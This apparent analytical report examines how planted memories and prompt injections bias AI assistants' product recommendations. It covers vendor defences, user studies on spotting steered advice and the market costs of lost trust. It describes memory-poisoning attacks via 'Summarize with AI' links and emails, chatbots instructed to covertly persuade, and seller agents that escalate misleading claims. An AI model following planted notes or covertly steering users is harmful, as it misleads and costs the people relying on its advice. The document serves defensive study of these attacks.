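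Lockdown Mode is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on, and OpenAI describes it as "not necessary for most users". That is reasonable for a setting that removes so many features, but it means most people who ask ChatGPT for advice won't have it.

Lockdown Mode would also do little for them. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting doesn't change memory, so a planted note about ABC would stay there and could still influence answers. An injection can also reach ChatGPT through a stored copy of a web page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI warns that this could lead to an incorrect answer. Lockdown Mode switches off shopping research, so ChatGPT gives fewer researched recommendations, but the recommendations it still gives aren't necessarily more reliable.

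In June, Microsoft (2026) described restrictions it has released for memory in the business version of Copilot. Copilot removes suspected injections before it saves anything, and a further check compares every explicit request to the memory tool with what the user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of a travel advisory and Copilot tries to save a booking provider, the check should detect the mismatch. It would be less likely to flag a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button, because that prompt contains the request to remember. Microsoft mentions the check only for explicit requests, so notes that Copilot infers in the background may not go through it.

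Copilot now also records memory changes in an organisation's audit logs, which makes it easier for companies to investigate an attack. According to Rehberger, Microsoft's documentation said in April that Copilot didn't do this. Microsoft wants security teams eventually to be able to trace a memory from the original document to the answers it influenced. It also says a memory should carry a record of its source before the system saves it, but it presents this as a design principle and doesn't claim that Copilot already does it fully. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks the checks stop.

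Unlike Lockdown Mode, these checks appear to run without the user turning them on, although Microsoft notes that some features depend on an organisation's licence and settings. Microsoft's description doesn't mention asking users to confirm a memory before Copilot saves it. Asking each time would be awkward in ChatGPT, which now builds memories in the background from past chats. OpenAI could ask far fewer questions by having users confirm only the notes that came from outside material or that praise a company.

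Users can also keep a conversation out of memory by using a temporary or incognito chat, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offered by 2025. This is a good way to read a suspicious page, but the user has to choose it beforehand, and someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" on a recipe has no obvious reason to do so.

### Rules for actions don't cover advice

A payment rule can be strict because software can identify the recipient and compare it with a list. A recommendation to call ABC Travel Support is harder to restrict because there is no such list for good advice, and the recommendation is text in an answer, which the assistant has to be able to show the user.

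Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CaMeL, which they say can't stop attacks that only turn one text into another, such as an email that makes the assistant summarise it falsely. The summary goes to the user, who is entitled to read it, so it breaks no rule. CaMeL guarantees that the email can't add a step to the plan, but the summary may still be false.

An agent that buys things for its user is easier to protect. If the user hasn't approved ABC, a rule that limits payments to approved companies can stop the agent from booking through it. An employer could likewise limit travel bookings to its own portal. The bad recommendation would still appear, but the agent couldn't spend money on it.

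Asking the user for approval helps less against a biased recommendation than against theft. Users will probably refuse an unexpected transfer to a stranger, but they will probably approve a purchase from ABC if their assistant has just explained why ABC is the best choice. In Microsoft's hypothetical CFO case, people approved the cloud contract because of research that the planted memory had biased.

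Developers could apply CaMeL's approach to the information a model uses when it gives advice. For example, when a user asks for a product recommendation, software could withhold from the model every memory that came from an outside source and that the user hadn't confirmed. The model would then never see the note about ABC when the user asked whom to call, however well the attacker had written it. This rule would be stricter than favouring reliable sources, and the software wouldn't have to judge whether the recommendation was good.

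Such a rule would make the assistant ignore a friend's emailed restaurant tip as well as a planted one. The software would also need a reliable record of each memory's source, which Dash, Ge and colleagues found lacking in current systems. The rule wouldn't stop a planted prompt that arrived as the user's own words, or a false page that the assistant reads while answering, since the assistant can't recommend a current product without reading something written by outsiders.

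For those pages, a company can do little more than show the user where the claim came from. For example, it could add a warning that the assistant found ABC only on ABC's own website and that the user's employer lists a different provider. This protects users only if they read the warning and act on it.

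## Whether users notice steered or mistaken AI output

Researchers have tested how often people notice biased or mistaken AI output by giving them either assistants that secretly promote certain products or summaries that contain a deliberate mistake. Most participants did not notice the bias or mistake, and labels helped less than one might hope.

### Choosing a book with a biased chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

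Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three versions, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
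|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

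The chatbot wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats when describing the others. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the others in this way, though the researchers didn't vary this experimentally. The chatbot often exaggerated but rarely made outright false claims, so a user could check the facts about the recommended book, find them accurate, and still not realise that the chatbot had undersold a better one.

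The chatbot's developer gave the instruction to persuade, so the model was likely to follow it. A planted memory has less authority. In MemoryDojo, the basic attack on the A-MEM memory system affected about 21% of later tasks. The chatbot won over 39 more people in 100 than the search page did. If each affected answer had been equally persuasive, the planted memory would have changed the choices of about 8 users in 100. The two tests are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows why the 61% figure shouldn't be applied directly to memory poisoning.

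Salvi and colleagues also told participants not to look the books up online or use other AI tools, so the experiment measures only what people notice from the conversation itself. People would probably check more when choosing a pension fund than when choosing a $7 novel.

### What the "Sponsored" label changed

People in the labelled version knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw which ones. More than half still chose a sponsored book. The label and warning together lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

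Labels may still help. Going by the published standard errors, their true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even a 12-point drop would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the search page. The researchers ran the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

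The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that the labels were on the screen. Some people may have seen the label but regarded the sponsorship as normal advertising rather than bias. They would then have scored zero despite knowing which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

Recommendation poisoning is harder to label than advertising. A company that sells advertising knows which products to label "Sponsored", but it can't label a recommendation that an outsider has secretly influenced.

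### Harmful advice about money

Steered advice can still lead to a good choice, such as a good book. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was bad for the user. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included an excessive purchase and a product that didn't exist.

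Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help them, the second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the simple manipulative agent and 59.6% with the one that used tactics. The figure for the helpful agent is 28.3% in the paper's results section but 35.8% in its abstract, which also gives 62.3% for the simple manipulative agent. Manipulation therefore added between 24 and 33 percentage points, depending on the agent and on which figures are right. In the emotional scenarios it added about 29 points.

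In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of people who talked to the simple manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% of those who faced the tactics. These are only about 5 and 11 people. Others may have been suspicious without mentioning it, because the researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives. But 87% and 79% of the two groups, respectively, called the agent helpful. The tactics seem to have made the agent easier to detect, yet both groups switched to harmful options about equally often, so noticing that an adviser has an agenda may not be enough to resist the advice.

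These were imaginary decisions with no money at stake, and there was no labelled version. Even so, these results and those of the book experiment suggest that ordinary users are unlikely to notice most steered advice from the conversation alone.

### When a wrong summary changes what people remember

Users can also check an assistant's output against what they already know. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well this works when people have seen the event themselves, in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. The study concerns human memory and mistaken summaries. It did not involve planted assistant memories or purchases, and it did not test news summaries, although The National presented it as if it had.

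Participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a ChatGPT summary that named either the correct sign or the other one. The researchers then asked which sign the video had shown and, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, told participants to answer from their memory of the video, not the summary. The analysis included 328 people. Among those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

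Every participant read either the accurate or the misleading summary, so some of that gap may come from the accurate summary helping people who had forgotten the sign. There were only two possible answers, so 44.8% is about what guessing would produce. Even after an accurate summary, 16.4% got the sign wrong, so some of the misled group would have done so anyway. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that the misleading summary implanted a false memory in more than half of the people who read it.

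The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% answered correctly when they believed it came from an AI and 43.4% when they believed it came from a person. The difference wasn't significant, but with roughly 80 people in each group, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a moderate benefit from the label is still possible. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

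SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the researchers edited the summaries to swap the signs, so the wrong sign wasn't ChatGPT's own mistake. They had separately asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit anyone. A witness would probably notice that omission more easily than a wrong road sign, but the experiment didn't test this.

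Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can change what witnesses remember. Written text can have this effect whether a person or an AI wrote it, and conversation may make the effect stronger. The MIT Media Lab reports that chatbots slipping false details into a conversation produced more false memories than ordinary text containing misinformation.

This could weaken Microsoft's suggestion that users look through their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. A user who reads that they prefer a certain hotel chain might come to believe they once said so, especially if they have stayed there. Sim and colleagues didn't test this, and people may know their own preferences better than they remember a road sign they saw for a few seconds.

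### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* notes that most Americans say they don't trust AI. But in the University of California, San Diego study it describes, people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one written by a person. When the researchers asked the AI about the products, it made things up 60% of the time.

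The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because people can distrust AI in general and still trust a particular recommendation. Someone who worries about AI taking jobs may still find its shopping advice useful. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

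*First Impressions* (2026) measured people's opinions and behaviour in the same task. Participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries outweighed the reviews about twice as often as participants realised. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. The paper concludes that making such people more sceptical may achieve little, since they are already sceptical and don't realise how much the summaries affect them. It suggests prompting them to think about this influence before they decide.

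Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) combined people's AI assistant conversations with records of their searches and browsing, and found that assistants can move people towards brands they hadn't previously engaged with. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because the researchers didn't control which brands the assistants named. A person who asks about running shoes may have been about to visit several shoe companies' websites anyway.

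Following a recommendation would be less risky if people checked its sources. AI summaries reduce people's motivation to check, according to Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025). Although this finding doesn't measure how many links people open, it suggests that listing sources under an answer will protect fewer people than a company might expect.

Users may also not know when to check. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that people often only partly understand what an assistant remembers, how it recalls it and how this affects its answers. A user who doesn't know that a stored preference shaped a recommendation has little reason to check the assistant's memory for it.

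### Asking the assistant why

Microsoft also suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This takes a few seconds and can work well when the planted note makes a false claim about the user. If ChatGPT told the diver from OpenAI's shopping example that it had recommended a flash trigger because it was from the diver's favourite brand, the diver would know this was wrong.

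Asking the assistant to explain a recommendation works less well when the note in its memory makes a claim about the world. For example, a note might say that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider. If the user asks why the assistant recommended ABC, the same model reads the same note and replies that ABC is the official provider. The explanation accurately reflects the note, but it doesn't help the user tell whether the claim is true.

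The explanation may also sound more certain than its source, because memory systems can store a tentative claim as a confident fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) recommends preserving the original uncertainty, so that an assistant could at least tell the user the claim was doubtful.

References don't fully solve this, because memory can affect which ones the assistant chooses. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave agents built on six models different stored memories and recorded which news outlets they cited. Memories of the user's preferred outlets, Republican identity or distrust of the media changed the citations, while a memory about houseplants made no detectable difference. A planted preference could likewise lead an assistant to cite pages that support it, and a user who opened those links would find that they seem to confirm the answer.

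An explanation can also leave out information that would have changed the user's mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models whose stored memories described the user as anxious and fond of short answers. When the user asked for a simple answer, the models dropped information that mattered to the decision. Telling the models never to omit such information mostly led them to add a line saying they had left something out. Having them first list the essential points without seeing the user's profile restored more of the information.

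Even a complete explanation of a recommendation leaves out any preferences the assistant never learned. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. For example, it might ask a camera buyer about battery life but never about weight. The buyer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the camera that best fits the answers, although the buyer would have preferred a lighter one. The paper demonstrates this with simulated shoppers, so it doesn't measure how often real ones would be misled.

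In the email experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the full attack on OpenClaw rarely succeeded when the user asked the agent to report what it had done. But the user asked while the agent was still reading the email. Weeks later, the agent may have only the stored note, with no record of how it got there.

Users can ask which stored memories affected the recommendation and where each came from, although the assistant may not have kept that information. They can also turn memory off and ask for the recommendation again in a new chat. If ABC disappears from the answer, a stored note is a likely reason. However, losing access to the user's genuine stored preferences can also change the answer, and models often vary their answers anyway, so asking more than once helps. This test would not detect a false web page, because the assistant can find the page again without memory.

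### When people do become more careful

Some participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues resisted the AI's advice, keeping their original good choice in 29.9% of the emotional decisions and 12.6% of the financial ones. The researchers suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in emotional matters and so discount the agent's advice. If so, users may be least guarded about the financial and shopping questions that interest the companies behind recommendation poisoning.

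People can also change their minds after learning that someone has steered them. At the end of the book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so about one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up. In the search group, the share fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

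The people who had seen the labels from the start were just as likely to change their minds as the others. The debriefing added little to what the labels had already shown them about which books were sponsored, so they were probably reacting to the explanation that the chatbot had been manipulating them. Telling users specifically what the chatbot did may therefore work better than a label, but an AI company can do this only if it has detected the attack.

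Without that, people have to notice the harm themselves, and a biased recommendation often causes no obvious error. Someone who books an adequate but overpriced hotel may never compare it with the one the assistant would otherwise have recommended, and so would have no reason to be more careful next time.

Distrusting everything an AI writes can also make readers worse informed, since AI summaries are often good. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that a "Made with AI" label led people to discount accurate text along with false text. In two experiments reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people scored higher on a history test after reading AI summaries than after reading expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles, whether or not they knew that an AI had written the summaries.

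*Beyond "Made with AI"* proposes showing how much evidence supports a text instead of who wrote it. In its user study, this helped people tell accurate text from fabrication when the display was correct. But the paper also found that a misconception can appear to have plenty of evidence. Thomas Germain's hot-dog title might have looked well supported once enough pages had repeated it.

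## What a loss of trust would cost consumers and businesses

Planted recommendations can cost people money in two ways. Some people follow bad advice, and others hear about the attacks and stop using advice that was mostly good. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), a study of fake reviews on Amazon, calls these effects "misinformation" and "mistrust" and estimates them separately. When an AI company warns its users about an attack, it may reduce the first loss and increase the second, so it matters which is larger.

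### When advice is worth checking

A hypothetical shopper can check a recommendation for $10, counting the value of their time, and would lose $500 on a bad purchase. If outsiders have manipulated a share *p* of recommendations, and each of those leads to a bad purchase, following advice unchecked costs the shopper $500 × *p* on average. Checking costs $10 every time, so skipping the check saves money only if *p* is below 10/500, or 2%.

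This assumes that a check always reveals the manipulation. In practice, checks probably miss some of it, since a steered answer may contain only true statements about the product it favours. If a check reveals the manipulation only half the time, it saves $250 × *p* on average and isn't worth $10 until *p* reaches 4%.

Distrust can cost more than the attacks. If the manipulation rate is 1%, 1,000 shoppers who don't check their purchases lose about $5,000 in total. If news of an attack leads all of them to check every purchase, they avoid that loss but use $10,000 worth of time.

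Other shoppers will stop using the assistant. Suppose its advice saves someone $8 compared with choosing alone. Checking the advice costs $10, which is more than it saves, so they will either follow it unchecked or stop asking. If they believe 5% of recommendations are planted, they expect to lose an average of $25 per purchase and stop asking. But if the true rate is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 50 cents, and they are giving up a net benefit of $7.50 per purchase.

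The threshold also depends on how much a bad recommendation could cost. If a bad purchase costs only $20, a $10 check isn't worthwhile until half of all recommendations are bad. If a bad decision could cost $50,000 in retirement savings, the same check is worthwhile once 0.02% of recommendations are bad. It therefore makes little sense to trust an assistant equally on every subject.

Nobody has measured the real rate for ordinary shopping questions. In Podqi's test, 8% of ChatGPT answers showed a scam or knock-off shop. That is well above 2%, but those shops weren't necessarily targeting AI, and most people who buy a knock-off lose much less than $500.

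### Akerlof's market for "lemons"

The example treats the manipulation rate as fixed, but sellers respond to what works. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how dishonest sellers can drive honest ones out of a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows how good it is, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

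In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so both sides could gain from the sale of every car. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. Nobody buys at any other price *P* either, because the average quality is then *P*/2, which buyers value at only 0.75*P*.

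If buyers could see each car's quality, trading every car would produce an average gain of 0.5 per car. Akerlof therefore counts both cheated buyers' losses and the honest trade that no longer takes place as costs of dishonesty.

An AI recommendation looks the same to a shopper whether the hotel earned it or planted it. Suppose an honest hotel spends $100,000 a year on better service, which earns it more recommendations and an extra $150,000 in profit before that cost. A rival plants the same recommendations for $1,000. After some bad stays, shoppers follow recommendations half as often. The honest hotel's better service now brings in $75,000, which is less than it costs. The rival also gets $75,000 but spends only $1,000. The honest hotel would make more money by cutting its spending on service and copying the rival.

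The honest hotel also can't keep the full benefit of its honesty. When it deserves its recommendation, shoppers learn that recommendations are reliable, which helps every recommended hotel, including the one that cheated. Akerlof describes the same problem in any market where buyers judge a product by the average quality of its group.

Hotels differ from Akerlof's used cars in ways that protect honest sellers. Guests can read reviews, demand refunds and refuse to return, so a bad hotel that relies on planted notes must keep finding new guests. Akerlof also points out that merchants can profit by identifying good products and guaranteeing them. An AI company could do the same if it could tell earned recommendations from planted ones, but that would require much better records of where its information came from.

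A badge might help consumers avoid some bad recommendations. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulated a lemons market in which people chose among AI systems of different quality. It concludes that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices, as long as it reliably flags the bad systems. An assistant could similarly mark a recommendation that rests only on the seller's own website. Attackers would then target the badge itself, because a seller who obtained a good one by deception would gain more than before.

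### What fake reviews did to shoppers and sellers

The closest large body of evidence is on fake reviews, which are also sellers' praise that shoppers mistake for independent opinion. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose sellers bought Amazon reviews through private Facebook groups. It used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the reviews, and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose. The paper concluded that fake reviews mostly promote low-quality products, as the lemons argument would predict.

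*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how much shoppers lose to fake reviews. In the experiment, 10,000 people in the UK chose one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. One product was better than the rest, three were average and one was worse. Some participants saw fake praise for the worst product, which made them more likely to choose a low-quality one. The estimated loss was about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

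Gandhi and colleagues found a much smaller loss on Amazon itself. They followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought fake reviews, along with close competitors, and surveyed shoppers about how common they thought fake reviews were. They then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen without the fake reviews, without the distrust, or without either. The table shows the changes from a market with no fake reviews and fully trusting shoppers, after sellers have adjusted their prices. The percentages come from Gandhi and colleagues' published totals.

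| Situation | Shoppers' welfare | Unit sales of sellers who buy reviews | Unit sales of honest sellers | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.8% | +27.6% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, distrustful shoppers | +0.2% | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, distrustful shoppers | −0.7% | +25.4% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

Nearly all the harm to shoppers came from following bad advice. Distrust led them to make mostly small mistakes, such as choosing a product that was almost as good. Distrust also made high ratings less useful to sellers, who had to compete more on price. With both effects present, the average shopper lost $0.15 according to the results section of the 2024 draft, or $0.24 according to its introduction.

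The studies' different settings may explain the gap between this loss and the 12 cents per dollar in the British experiment. The experiment offered only five products, one of which had fake reviews, whereas shoppers in the Amazon sample could choose among many honest products, and sellers who bought reviews made about one in six sales. The cost of planted recommendations will similarly depend on how common they are and how many alternatives the assistant shows.

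The evidence supports only part of the lemons argument. Total unit sales on Amazon fell by 0.3%, so fake reviews didn't come close to destroying the market. But honest sellers' sales fell by 4.1%, while sales rose by about a quarter for sellers who bought reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports slightly larger effects from a later version of the study, in which dishonest sellers gained 27.2% and honest ones lost 4.4%. Distrust made things worse for honest sellers but did shoppers little harm.

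The price cuts may not carry over to AI assistants. They help shoppers who compare several products, but someone who accepts an assistant's single suggestion may never see the cheaper offer. The Amazon model also leaves out the extra time people would spend on research if they stopped using an assistant. Distrust of AI advice could therefore harm shoppers more than distrust of reviews.

Planting a recommendation is also cheaper than buying a review. A seller who buys a review usually refunds the reviewer for the product and still pays Amazon's commission. Gandhi and colleagues put the total at roughly the cost of making the product plus a quarter of its price, so a review of a $40 product that costs $15 to make would cost about $25. Most sellers who bought reviews could recover the cost of their first one within a few quarters. A "Summarize with AI" link costs nothing, but the memory it plants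 influences only one user, while a fake review influences everyone who looks at the product.

### Whether some distrust would help

Many people may already trust AI advice too much, so losing some of that trust could help them. If the hypothetical shopper with the $10 check thinks that 0.5% of recommendations are planted when the true rate is 4%, they skip the check and lose an average of $20 per purchase. A warning that persuades them to check would save them an average of $10 per purchase.

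Research on reviews partly supports this view. Akesson and colleagues found that fake reviews had less effect on people who distrusted reviews in general. Educating participants about fake reviews cut the harm by 44%, which would reduce a loss of 12 cents per dollar to about 7 cents. Fake reviews had more effect on people who often shopped online, so experience alone didn't protect them. In the Amazon study, distrust also slightly reduced the harm fake reviews did to shoppers.

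Distrust doesn't necessarily make people good at spotting fakes. Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but did poorly at identifying which products had them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, a poor sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, one of the better signs of a credible rating. Reading the reviews didn't make them more accurate. When they distrusted the ratings, they often favoured expensive or sponsored products, though neither price nor sponsorship is a good guide to quality.

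People who give up on AI advice could make the same kind of mistake. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about accounting software and searches the web instead may find the very article in which a software company ranks itself first, though they would at least see whose website it was on.

A warning may also help some people while harming others. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* models a market in which only some shoppers know that fake reviews exist, and finds that raising awareness has opposite effects on those who know and those who don't.

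A little more distrust would probably help people who now don't check chatbots' answers at all, especially when they ask about health, savings or an obscure company. General suspicion of AI would be less useful, because it would make people check purchases too cheap to be worth the time and wouldn't help them work out which recommendation to doubt.

### Shops that depend on AI referrals

Online shops have more to lose from distrust each year because more of their customers arrive through AI assistants. Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, set an online shopping record in 2026. Americans spent $15.6 billion, and visits to US shops through links from AI services rose 91% from the year before, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026).

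These visitors were also 72% more likely than others to buy something and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). A year earlier, the figures were 17% and 35%. The data comes from Adobe, which sells a product that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers.

Growth in AI referrals has slowed, and it started from a very small base. Referrals rose 670% on Cyber Monday 2025 and 693.4% over the whole holiday season, according to Adobe's *Holiday Shopping Season Drove a Record $257.8 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe doesn't disclose what share of visits or revenue comes from AI, so these percentages can't show how much money depends on it. By comparison, paid search brought in 31.5% of Cyber Monday revenue.

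etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026) reports a much larger figure from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers. Salesforce forecast that AI tools would influence $75.8 billion, or about 21%, of the $357 billion spent online worldwide in the week of Cyber Monday. However, an AI tool can "influence" a purchase that the customer would have made anyway.

If a shop gets 5% of its visits from AI services, and each brings in about twice as much revenue as an ordinary visit, those visits account for almost 10% of its revenue. The shop wouldn't lose all of that if people stopped trusting assistants, because many people who click a link in ChatGPT have probably already decided what to buy, and some would find the shop another way.

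Small honest shops would probably find it hardest to replace these customers. A shopper who no longer trusts recommendations may choose a famous brand instead, just as Amazon shoppers fell back on price and sponsorship. Small brands were also the most likely to lose out to fake shops in Podqi's test, so they could suffer from both the manipulation and people's reaction to it.

A shop could respond by planting its own recommendations. This might work for a while, but it risks a penalty from Google and adds to the distrust that threatens the shop's referrals. Each shop bears only a tiny part of the harm from that distrust, so self-interest won't stop the practice.

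### Firms that let AI choose their suppliers

A firm can usually afford to check more than a shopper can, and the CFO in Microsoft's hypothetical case would have been wise to order an independent review of the cloud contract. If a review costs $20,000 and a bad contract would cost $2 million, the review pays for itself once the chance of manipulation exceeds 1%.

The check is harder to justify when a software agent makes hundreds of small choices. A research agent that needs data, for example, may have to pick one of several competing tools from their descriptions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such a market from real tools, ten that claimed to provide Amazon data and ten that claimed to provide Instagram data. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description each round. The researchers told the seller agents only to get their tools chosen more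 often, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

Claude Code and Codex acted as the buyers. Each received one question at a time, such as a product's price, and picked a tool using only the tools' descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew whether the chosen tool would have answered the question.

When the experiment was repeated with five different models as sellers, all five came to claim more than their tools usually delivered. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and the buyers did about as well as before. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more and copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from bad, and the buyers started choosing by position in the list. On Amazon questions, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% they would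 have got by choosing at random. On Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%.

Mild exaggeration hurt good sellers even when buyers noticed no difference. In seven of the ten combinations of model and platform, the most capable tool's share of the choices fell by at least ten percentage points. This fits the lemons argument well, since the best tool gained less from being the best. Nobody had attacked the buyers or planted anything in their memory, so ordinary competition could produce some of the same losses as recommendation poisoning.

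The experiment removed most of what protects buyers in practice. Its buyers couldn't see prices, company names or how many people used a tool. Every question started a new session, so they couldn't learn from a tool's earlier failures. They also couldn't leave the market, which is how Akerlof's buyers respond.

Firms can protect themselves more easily than those results suggest. Four of the ten Amazon tools answered none of the 360 questions, so a firm that tried each tool on a single question would have ruled out all four. Testing works well for data tools because the firm can look up the right answer. It works less well for choosing a law firm or a ten-year cloud contract, because the buyer learns the quality only after paying.

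### What the AI companies stand to lose

An AI company earns money only while people use its assistant, so it should want them to trust its advice. Advertising complicates this. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and announced in August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, that was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's total revenue at the time.

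OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* says the ads now reach 89 countries, while The Information says 83.

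The analytics company Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad in August, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Users can see the labels, but they can't verify that the ads don't influence the answers. Someone who sees an ad for a hotel under an answer that recommends the same hotel may well suspect that the hotel paid for both. Advertising could make people doubt honest recommendations even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

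So far, there is little sign of a lasting backlash against OpenAI's ads. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* cites a measure of public sentiment about them that rose from −17.9% at launch to 49.3% by mid-April. Some of the most positive comments came from marketers and businesses, though, so the measure may be a poor guide to what ordinary users think. Anthropic saw a chance to compete on trust, keeping Claude free of ads and criticising OpenAI's decision to run them in its first Super Bowl commercials.

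Amazon shows how a company's interest in trust can differ from its users' interest in good advice. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that Amazon earned the most when sellers bought fake reviews and shoppers believed them, and the least when it had removed the fakes but shoppers stayed suspicious. Removing fake reviews quietly would therefore cost Amazon money, because it would lose the extra sales without regaining trust.

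It is less clear whether Amazon would profit from removing both the fake reviews and the distrust. According to the text of the 2024 draft, this would slightly reduce Amazon's revenue, but the draft's totals show a gain of about 1%. The newer version, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), states in its abstract that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

OpenAI has less reason than Amazon to tolerate manipulation. Amazon takes a commission on every sale, including those that result from fake reviews. OpenAI closed its in-chat checkout after six months, so it probably earns little when a planted recommendation leads to a purchase. Planted recommendations also compete with its ads, because a hotel that can get into ChatGPT's answers for free has less reason to pay for an ad below them.

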